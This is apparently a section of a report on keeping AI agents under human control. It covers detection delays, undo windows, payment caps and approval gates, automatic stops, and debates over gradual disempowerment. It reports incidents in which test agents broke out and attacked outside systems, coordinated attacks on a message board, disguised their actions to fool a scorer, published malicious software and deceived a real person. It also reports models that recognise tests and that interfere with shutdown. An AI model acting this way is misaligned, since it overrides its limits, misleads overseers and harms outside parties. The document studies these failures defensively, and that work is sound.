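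Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, says the early probes were each too weak to trigger an escalation. The three routine steps in the purchasing example present the same difficulty. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert drew attention to unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but investigating it led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack on 20 July. This was 12 days after the agents regained internet access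 and nine days after they entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about breaking the rules. But OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques using lessons from this incident, so success on the same incident is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different one.

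### How the fault spread between agents

OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the board within hours of its first message. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

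A fault that spreads can do far more damage within the same detection delay. Suppose ten purchasing agents share a file of notes and pick up the same fault, but the company still has only two reviewers. The reviewers check one action in 100 instead of one in ten. At an error rate of 0.1%, they still need 50 hours to have a 95% chance of finding the fault, but by then the agents will have taken about 300 wrong actions instead of 30.

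Many of the agents at OpenAI also aimed to falsify the record of what they had done. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions that an agent had disguised, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received. The two findings may concern different records. The agents in the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but an altered transcript would also have misled a human reviewer who relied on it.

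In their review, Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's own report or examine how the company had investigated the incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. But they took no payment from OpenAI, had access to over a thousand unedited transcripts, and say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

### Incidents that nobody had noticed

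Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports what the company found when OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted it to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and the next day found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

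Anthropic's instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left a connection open, so the models had not broken out of a sealed environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the access was unintentional. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic did not find the incident until its July review.

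Random checks would have been a poor way to find these cases. The cases involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched. Reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. Anthropic instead looked for signs of internet access, which was much faster but could find only what the search covered. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

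| Incident | Began | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Up to 2.5 days |
| The same incident | 11 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | Anthropic, on 24 July | About 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, in August | About 6 to 8 months |

These delays are probably shorter than is typical for such faults, because the table can't include incidents that nobody has found. For the same reason, a company that averages the delays in its own incident log will underestimate the typical delay.

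### The European Union's response

In October 2026 the European Commission asked both companies for more information about the incidents, including whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

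It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October. Some legal experts have doubts because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers such tests, a developer could escape the Act's penalties for harm its agents did to outsiders.

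### When an agent recognises a test

A company can shorten the detection delay by testing the agent often with dummy tools, but only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work. If it recognises every test and behaves well each time, the fault doesn't change its error rate in tests. The KL divergence for those tests is then zero, so no number of them will reveal the fault.

Apollo Research ran into this difficulty when Claude 4.6 kept remarking that it was being tested. Tests can still reveal bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of a hacking scenario, according to Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to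 persuade a real person to approve malicious code. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the model was deliberately given internet access, unlike in Anthropic's own tests.

The counts alone don't show whether the agents recognised the test. If Mythos 5 thought the person was part of the test, it might behave differently towards someone it knew was real. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other two actions, may be safer, or it may have held back because it recognised the test. An operator can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

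A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In one incident that Anthropic found, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company it was attacking was real, but carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three models in three different situations.

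Test results can mislead even when recognition plays no part. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through four safety tests and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is no better than chance. The tests covered different risks, so a model may really be safe in one respect and unsafe in another. Even so, a good score on one test is a poor reason to check an agent's real work less often.

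### Measuring the delay directly

The company can also measure its detection delay by planting harmless faults in the agent's ordinary work. For example, a manager could arrange with a supplier for one order a month to contain an obvious mistake, and record how long it takes before anybody reports it. Nobody else should know about the exercise. If nobody reports the mistake within 30 days, the company should record the delay as "over 30 days", because leaving it out would make the average delay look shorter than it is.

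Each drill should continue until someone with the authority to stop the agent understands what is wrong. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before July, so a drill that ended at the first alert would not have revealed the main weakness. The company should also keep a list of the alerts that staff investigated and dismissed, and review it whenever a new alert arrives.

Reviewers can find some faults sooner by checking the work where faults are most likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent might be an order for an item that no supplier has in stock, or one that the agent has already tried to place ten times. The reviewers could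 use half of their spare checks on such orders and the other half on orders chosen at random, since a fault can also begin in work that seems to be going well.

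## Finding the point after which harm cannot be undone

A detection delay of two days is harmless if people can undo the agent's action for a week, and useless if they have an hour. An operator keeps control of an action only if

detection delay + response time < time to undo.

The time to undo is the time between an action and the last moment somebody can reverse it. Response time here includes the time it takes to carry out the reversal, such as by phoning the bank.

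Suppose the company's bank now lets it recall a payment within 24 hours. By the simple estimate, the company takes about 39 hours to notice a fault that doubles the agent's error rate, and it needs another half hour to respond. In those 39.5 hours the agent makes 237 payments. The company can recall the 144 from the last 24 hours, but not the 93 from the first 15.5 hours. At an error rate of 2%, only about two of those 93 will be wrong, but the company can't get that money back however it responds to the alarm.

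The comparison has to use elapsed time on both sides. The 39 hours are hours of checking, and reviewers who work eight hours a day would finish on the fifth day, 103 hours after they began. Even the better-tuned alarm, which needs 11 hours of checking, would sound after 27 hours and miss the bank's deadline.

The company can detect faults sooner or keep actions reversible for longer, as PocketOS's hosting company did when it began to delay deletions. With reviewers working around the clock, holding each payment for 16 hours before it leaves would extend the time to undo it to 40 hours, just over the 39.5 hours needed. But 39 hours is only the average delay in finding a fault. If delays vary as much as the waiting times between random events, over a third of faults would still be found too late. Finding 95% of them in time would require a window of nearly 118 hours.

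### Sorting actions by how far people can undo them

To apply the criterion, an operator has to ask of each kind of action whether anyone can restore the earlier state, for how long, at what cost, and whether somebody else has already acted on the result. The answers for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Action | Can the company restore the earlier state? | For how long? | At what cost? | Who may have acted on it? |
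|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a stock level | Nothing has changed | No limit | None | Nobody |
| Change a draft order | Yes, from a saved copy | While the copy exists | Almost none | A colleague who edited the draft |
| Place an order | Nearly, by cancelling | Until the goods leave | A cancellation fee | The supplier, who may have turned other customers away |
| Pay an invoice | Only with the bank's help | 24 hours | A fee and staff time | The recipient, who may have withdrawn the money |
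| Send one supplier's prices to another | No | No time at all | Unknown | The supplier who read them |

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rate actions by how hard they are to undo, from R0 (no effect) through R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable at a known cost) and R3 (hard to recover) to R4 (irreversible). An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or used the result. Under these rules, a payment is R3 until the bank's deadline for recalling it, because the recall needs the bank's cooperation, and R4 after that.

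In a classification of 536 tools that agents can use, 62% only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 57% were irreversible. Anthropic judged 0.8% of actual tool calls irreversible. That share is far lower partly because agents spend most of their time reading.

The labels are provisional. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with an AI system's help, 75 ratings matched the original labels and 67 were more severe. The sample included all 31 tools originally labeled restorable, but Sufi rated only two tools restorable. People who classify actions quickly may therefore overestimate how many they can fully undo.

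An undo command can also do damage. In one set of experiments, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited it afterwards, and the researchers then restored the saved copy. In all eight cases, this removed the colleague's work along with the agent's mistake. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Merging the changes saved the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, the software left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. The longer a fault lasts, the more later work there is to protect, so undoing an action tends to get harder even before the point after which the harm cannot be undone.

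Several systems now include ways to undo an agent's actions. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), SagaLLM prepares a compensating step for each action and runs those steps in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS keeps a list of what its agents did so that a separate agent can revert it. *L3M* (2026) saves a file's old contents before each change, but cannot take back what the outside world has already seen. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the general point that software can always return an agent's own context to an earlier state, but can only partly do the same for the world.

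Restoring an agent to an earlier state without also reversing its effects in the world can cause new harm. If a company restores yesterday's copy of its agent, the invoices paid since then may look unpaid, and the agent may pay them again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

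### How well agents judge what they can undo

An agent that recognised irreversible actions could stop before taking them, without waiting for a reviewer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair and refuse or ask in the other, which differed in a single detail, such as a contradiction between two records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, while acting at random would score at most 25%.

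The agents were no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

Newer models are more cautious than earlier ones when a tool's output shows that a request is ambiguous. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to cancel a reservation under a name that matched two. When the search returned one reservation and a count of two, 36 earlier models acted in 54% of runs. Three newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled. But when the search gave no sign of a second match, the newer models acted in at least 93% of runs. Their caution depended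 on what the search tool returned, which the operator can change.

The same study gave 13 of the earlier models a way to undo the action. Models that had tended to hold back now acted more often, but 11 of the 12 that acted told the user about their doubt in no more than half of the runs in which they acted. An undo tool extends the time in which an action can be undone, but an agent that acts despite a doubt and doesn't mention it also lengthens the detection delay, because a user who hasn't heard of the doubt has no reason to use the tool.

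Agents can also fail to notice that a harmless-looking step makes a later one impossible. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests this with puzzles in which an agent reads records and may then travel back in time once to change a fact, but cannot change anything it has read. Four of the five models read the record they needed to leave unread in a quarter to three quarters of attempts. For three of those four, a one-sentence warning in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating the warning at every record prevented most of them. The puzzle is artificial, but the result suggests attaching a warning to the payment tool instead of relying on the general instructions.

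A separate program can make the judgement instead. Before an agent acts, Kang and colleagues' program looks for a series of steps that would reverse the action, scores the series by its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. In simulated customer service, this raised the average task score in eight of 18 combinations of model and type of work, mostly for weaker models. The strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they don't show whether blocking the actions was worthwhile. But if an agent already works well, such a filter is likely to block a good deal of its legitimate work.

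### Measuring which options remain

An irreversible step also limits which corrections remain possible later, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out. Researchers have tried to turn this into a number that a system could learn to keep low. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with reachability, R(x; y), which in its simplest form is the best chance of ever getting from state x to state y. They then compare the current state s with s′, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at its last step:

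d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum covers every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. The result, called relative reachability, is the average loss in the chance of reaching each state. Suppose the company can buy from any of ten suppliers. An agent that permanently offends one of them loses one option in ten and scores 0.1, while an agent that signs an exclusive contract with one supplier loses nine and scores 0.9. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to s′, gives both actions the maximum score of 1. Under that measure, an agent that had already broken one of 100 vases would have no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

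The choice of comparison state matters as much as the formula. If the agent compares the world with its state on the first day, it has an incentive to stop other people from making irreversible changes. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the agent instead compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it can earn a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt and then have reason to put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the world without the agent. Comparing with a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action avoids both problems, provided the calculation also follows each action's delayed effects.

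A related measure, attainable utility, estimates how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) puts both measures in the same family. Krakovna and colleagues tested them in tiny grid worlds, where a computer can list every state, but nobody can list every state of a company. The formula also gives every state the same weight, so closing ten useless options would count for more than closing one vital one. Operators can still apply the idea by asking which options they would have tomorrow without a proposed action but would lose by going ahead.

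### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has a value of its own when a choice is irreversible and better information will arrive later. They were writing about the development of natural areas, but the same reasoning applies to an agent's payments.

Suppose an action gains 100 with probability 0.95 and loses 1,500 otherwise. Its expected value is

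0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,500 = 20,

so an agent that considers only whether to act or not will act. Now suppose that waiting a day costs 10 and reveals which case holds. The company then acts only in the good case, and its expected value is

0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85.

Waiting is worth 85, compared with 20 for acting at once. It would still be the better choice at any cost below 75, the expected loss it avoids.

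Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information it provides is imperfect. If a day's wait exposes a bad case with probability q, waiting is worth 10 + 75q, which is more than 20 when q exceeds about 13%. But waiting helps only if someone learns something from it. A fraudulent change of bank details takes 45 days to confirm, so holding the payment for a day achieves nothing unless somebody calls the supplier that day.

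Acting at once can be better when a bad outcome is reversible. If the company could undo a bad outcome for 30 instead of losing 1,500, acting at once would be worth 93.5, more than the 85 from waiting. In this example, waiting is better only if a bad outcome costs more than 200. A purchasing agent that pauses before every action wastes money by delaying the reversible ones. Waiting can also cause a loss that cannot be undone, for instance if a discount expires or a hospital runs out of gloves, and then the company has to weigh the possible loss from waiting against the possible loss from acting.

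### How reversible steps add up

So far this section has considered one action at a time, but a company can also lose the ability to go back without taking any irreversible step. When the purchasing agent starts work, three experienced buyers could take over from it within a day, and the warehouse holds enough stock for 14 days. Over the next year, two buyers leave and the third moves to another team. The agent orders so precisely that the company cuts its stock to five days' worth. The accounts department connects its software to the agent's records.

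The company could have reversed any of these steps, and each one saved money. After a year, though, it would need 90 days to hire and train new buyers, and it would run out of goods in five days. The off switch still works, but no manager will dare to use it. The criterion for a payment also applies to the whole arrangement, so the company controls its purchasing only if it can restore the old way of working before the stock runs out. If both figures changed steadily over the year, it lost that ability in the second month, when everything was going well.

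*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering that separates a hazardous state from the harm it can lead to. In this account, people are in a hazardous state as soon as their well-being depends on the correct operation of a system they no longer control, even if that system is working perfectly. The company reached that state without any incident to log.

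### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the same could happen to a whole society. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people, since economies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and workers spend much of that money on what they want.

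If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people, people will no longer be needed for it and will lose much of their deliberate influence, even if no AI system seeks power. Workers who can be replaced gain little by striking, and people without wages buy less. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on close human oversight is slower than its rivals and may go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so the skills disappear before AI can replace them. The purchasing company would be doing this if it stopped hiring junior buyers.

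The argument for irreversibility is that losing control also removes the means of regaining it. For example, voters might want to protect human jobs, but by then the companies that profit from replacing workers would have the money to influence both the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

Much depends on whether AI will replace people in nearly all work, unlike earlier machines, which took over particular tasks and left people to move to others. It also matters whether people would resist in time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' theory counts only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out strikes, political movements, regulation and open conflict, all of which have changed the course of earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance,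 but expect growing corporate power to weaken it. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth loss of human power seem less likely, but the outcome could still be bad, since Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social disruption.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People might create this state by giving a useful system more and more access, or the system might acquire the access on its own. Misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger the loss of control.

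They expect economic and military competition to lead society into this state. Society would then be safe only if someone could guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong, and nobody can, because malfunctions are usually unknown until they happen. Solving misalignment would therefore not be enough. Loss of control might also be "suspended", either because safeguards are holding or because the system is still gathering resources, and people might not know which.

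Stix and colleagues present this as a theoretical model, and its conclusion that most paths eventually lead to loss of control depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a disaster is 1% every year, the chance of at least one over a century is 63%. If safety work halves the yearly risk each year, starting from 1%, the total chance never reaches 2%. They argue that each change in a system or its use brings a new risk, which would make a steady decline less likely but not impossible.

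The model also moves quickly from malfunction to loss of control. Its example of a malfunction is an old language model that explained the word "distribute" when asked about a rare string of characters. Most faults in a powerful system might be just as harmless, or make it stop working. The argument works only if some faults leave the system capable but make its actions dangerous.

### The case that failures stay recoverable

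Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world over decades and under human control, as electricity and the internet did. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly and trust a system with major tasks only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. A robot that robbed a shop when asked to fetch paperclips quickly, for example, would not be put in charge of a factory.

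They also argue that carelessness costs companies money. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was due to close after losing its licence. The essay calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle whether it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor name exceptions themselves. They leave out military AI, and they accept that regulation might come too late if adoption were very fast and that one agent controlling nearly every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. They also concede that the market has done little to make social media safer, because it is hard to prove what harm a recommendation algorithm has caused. That last exception matters most here because a slow loss of skills and alternatives is more like the harm from social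 media, with no single event to investigate, than like a wrong payment or a car crash, which somebody can trace to its cause.

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their view of the labour market, where US unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate, but he disagrees with them about danger. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who do not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. The main defence they propose is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as finding and repairing weaknesses in hospitals' computer systems. But they call governments' work on this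 so far "underwhelming".

A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, points out that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. This is a fair objection to the original paper's title, and it matters for the theory of gradual disempowerment, which assumes slow change. The employment figures count against the claim that AI had already begun to displace workers on a large scale by the spring, but they don't refute gradual disempowerment, which allows for a long period of growth and apparent prosperity. A sustained fall in labour's share of income would be a better test than unemployment, because people can keep their jobs while losing economic influence.

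The year's incidents support each side on different points. Some agents gained dangerous access before their organisations had decided to trust them. PocketOS's agent found its token by accident, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. If models can recognise tests or change after passing them, good behaviour in minor uses is also weaker evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. But ordinary defences contained the damage. PocketOS got its data back, Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and a package registry removed a Claude model's malicious software within about an hour.

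In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a break with past progress, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, and disagree mainly about how likely such a break is and whether institutions will use the time that slow adoption gives them.

### From costly failure to catastrophe

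A path from a wrong payment to a permanent loss of human control has several links, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Link | Observed or argued? |
|---|---|
| An agent does lasting harm that nobody authorised | Observed: 15 outside systems ran the malicious package before its removal |
| People learn of the harm too late to prevent it | Observed: Anthropic found that incident only in its July review |
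| A fault spreads from one agent to many | Observed among about 700 of OpenAI's agents, within one company's tests |
| People check less as they come to rely on agents | Observed among users of coding agents, though some still watch the work |
| An organisation can no longer afford to switch its agent off | Argued, from competition and the loss of skills |
| Society enters a state of vulnerability | Argued: Stix and colleagues call their model theoretical |
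| People permanently lose influence over economies and states | Argued by Kulveit and colleagues, disputed by Jedlička and by Narayanan and Kapoor |

The observed links come from separate incidents, and no single incident has included all of them. People recovered from each incident because they could still switch the agents off with little disruption. The first argued link would remove that option, and it is also the easiest to test. A company can find out how long its staff would need to take over from the agent and compare that with how long its stock would last.

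## Setting limits, stops and recovery plans

A company can switch off its purchasing agent without serious disruption if it still has its experienced buyers and two weeks of stock. To keep that option open, it has to decide before a fault occurs what the agent may do, what will stop it, and who will repair the damage. Each of these measures has drawbacks and can fail.

### Where the agent may work and what it may use

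Stix and colleagues propose that operators restrict where they deploy an AI system, which tools they give it, and what it may do with them. They chose these limits because operators can set them even though researchers don't agree on which abilities would let a system cause a loss of control, or how strong those abilities would have to be.

A deployment context is a task and the setting in which it is done. A system that transcribes an army's old documents carries less risk than one that helps select targets, although both work for the military. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm and could spread before anyone had time to respond. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. A purchasing company might let its agent order printer paper but leave surgical gloves to a human buyer. The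 company would have to keep paying the buyer, but the buyer could take over from the agent.

For each tool, the operator should ask whether the task requires it and what else the agent could do with it. Stix and colleagues distinguish having a tool from having permission to use it in a particular way. An agent with access to a social media site, for example, may have permission to read posts but not to publish them. Similarly, the purchasing agent needs to read suppliers' bank details but not to change them.

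Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, works out which limits software can enforce on a purchasing agent while the agent runs. Before an order goes out, software can check that the supplier is on an approved list and that a person has approved any purchase above €5,000 (an illustrative figure). It can't reliably judge whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, so Koch leaves that to audits and human review. A limit suits automatic enforcement if the software can observe the relevant facts in advance, the rule is clear-cut, and a later review would come too late. Koch has not tested the method on a working agent.

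Permissions often fail because they are too broad or out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and exploits it to change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs under a trusted agent's name, which delays detection. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every action, barring agents from changing their own permissions, and setting an expiry on any authority one agent passes to another.

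Tighter permissions make an agent less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect competition to push operators to loosen them. They also warn that more advanced systems might persuade people to grant more access, or find a way around the limits. An operator should therefore review permissions at fixed intervals. If the agent asks for more access, someone other than its usual user should decide.

### Choosing between a gate and a cap

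The company can't forbid payments altogether, because the agent's job includes paying suppliers. It can put an approval gate on them, or cap how many the agent makes. The size of a cap follows from how much damage the company can bear:

cap = tolerable number of irrecoverable payments / duration of the fault.

Suppose the company can tolerate at most five irrecoverable payments and a fault runs for 40 hours, about the time needed to notice a doubled error rate and respond, by the simple estimate. The cap is then 5/40 = 0.125 payments an hour, or one every eight hours. The agent needs to make 240 payments in those 40 hours, so this cap would almost halt purchasing.

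This calculation is cautious because it assumes that every payment during the fault is wrong and that the company can't recall any of them. If the bank can recall payments for 24 hours, only those from the first 16 hours are lost, and the cap rises to one payment every 3.2 hours, which is still far too few. A fault that made only 2% of payments wrong would cause about five wrong payments in 40 hours even at full speed, and a fault that affected every payment would probably be noticed much sooner. But the company doesn't know in advance which fault it will face.

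Approving every payment takes only a tenth of the two reviewers' capacity, so the gate is the better choice here. It can also shorten the detection delay, provided that a refusal pauses the agent until someone has found the cause. If reviewers recognise each wrong payment with probability d, the average number that get through before the first refusal is

(1 − d) / d.

Reviewers who recognise half of the wrong payments let one through, on average, before they catch one. If they recognised only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, they would let through more than six. If reviewers recognise a share d of wrong payments, the probability that more than five get through before they catch one is (1 − d)⁶, so d has to be at least about 39% to keep that probability below 5%. These calculations assume that reviewers judge each payment independently. Reviewers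 may approve every wrong payment if someone has falsified the supplier record they all check against.

If reviewers must approve every payment, those requested outside office hours are delayed, and the reviewers can keep up only when there are few payments. At 60 payments an hour, approvals would take all their time. The company might then require approval only for large payments and cap the rest.

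A loose cap is useful even with a gate. A limit of 12 payments an hour would rarely interfere with normal work, but it would protect the reviewers from an agent that suddenly submitted hundreds. Someone would need to approve an exception beforehand for the 120 invoices at the end of the month.

Caps have loopholes too:

- A cap on the number of payments doesn't limit their size, so the company also has to cap the total sum.
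- If the count resets at midnight, an agent can use its full allowance just before midnight and again just after. Counting over the previous 24 hours prevents this.
- Ten agents with separate caps can together spend ten times as much as one, so they need a shared cap as well.

### Automatic stops and rollback

An automatic stop can cut the agent off when it reaches a cap or fails a test of its limits. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends designing these circuit breakers so that a failure of the breaker itself disconnects the system. For example, the company's payment server could accept the agent's payments only while it receives a regular all-clear signal from a monitor. If the monitor crashes, payments stop. The drawback is that they stop even when nothing is wrong with the agent.

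Some AI models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests, so a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. For example, blocking an agent's access to a payment server prevents it from making payments through that server, even if it doesn't respond to commands.

A stop at the wrong moment can also cause damage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which a command interrupts a task between its destructive and constructive steps. If the purchasing agent has cancelled an order with one supplier but not yet placed it with another, the warehouse may run out of goods. The stop should therefore produce a list of unfinished tasks for a person to complete. False alarms waste work, and people who have seen several may hesitate to use the stop when they need it.

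After a stop, the company may want to return the agent and its records to an earlier state, which is called rollback. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, written for Australian government bodies, calls for rollback and secure decommissioning as well as off switches. An agent that isn't properly decommissioned may keep its access and continue acting. Rollback requires saved copies and people who know how to use them, and it can't reverse a payment the agent has already made. Carlucci and colleagues add that a correction can introduce new faults if it overlooks side effects of the original error, and that other automated systems may already have used the faulty output. The company should therefore compare the purchasing agent's restored records with those of the bank, the suppliers and the accounts department before restarting it.

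### Finding missing controls with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering for finding out how a system could become dangerous. Its starting point is that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly. It has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
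2. They draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe. People might fail to give it, give it when it isn't needed, give it too early or too late, or end it too soon or keep it up too long.
4. They look for causes, such as missing, late or wrong feedback, and write requirements that would prevent them.

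For the purchasing agent, one loss is money that the company can't recover, and one hazard is the agent paying wrong accounts faster than people can react. The table covers one command, a reviewer's order to pause payments.

| How the pause can be unsafe | Example | Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A supplier reports a missing payment, but the agent keeps paying | Missing feedback: the complaint goes to the sales team | Payment complaints go straight to the reviewers |
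| A reviewer gives it without need | A pause during the month-end peak leads a supplier to hold back a delivery | Wrong feedback: the screen compares the peak with an ordinary day | The screen shows the usual number for that date |
| It comes too late | The reviewer pauses payments after the bank's deadline for recalling them | Late feedback, and a rule that a manager must agree | Complaints arrive within minutes, and any reviewer can pause payments alone |
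| It ends too soon | Payments resume and the fault continues | Wrong feedback: the agent reports that it has fixed the problem | Someone checks the bank's records before payments resume |

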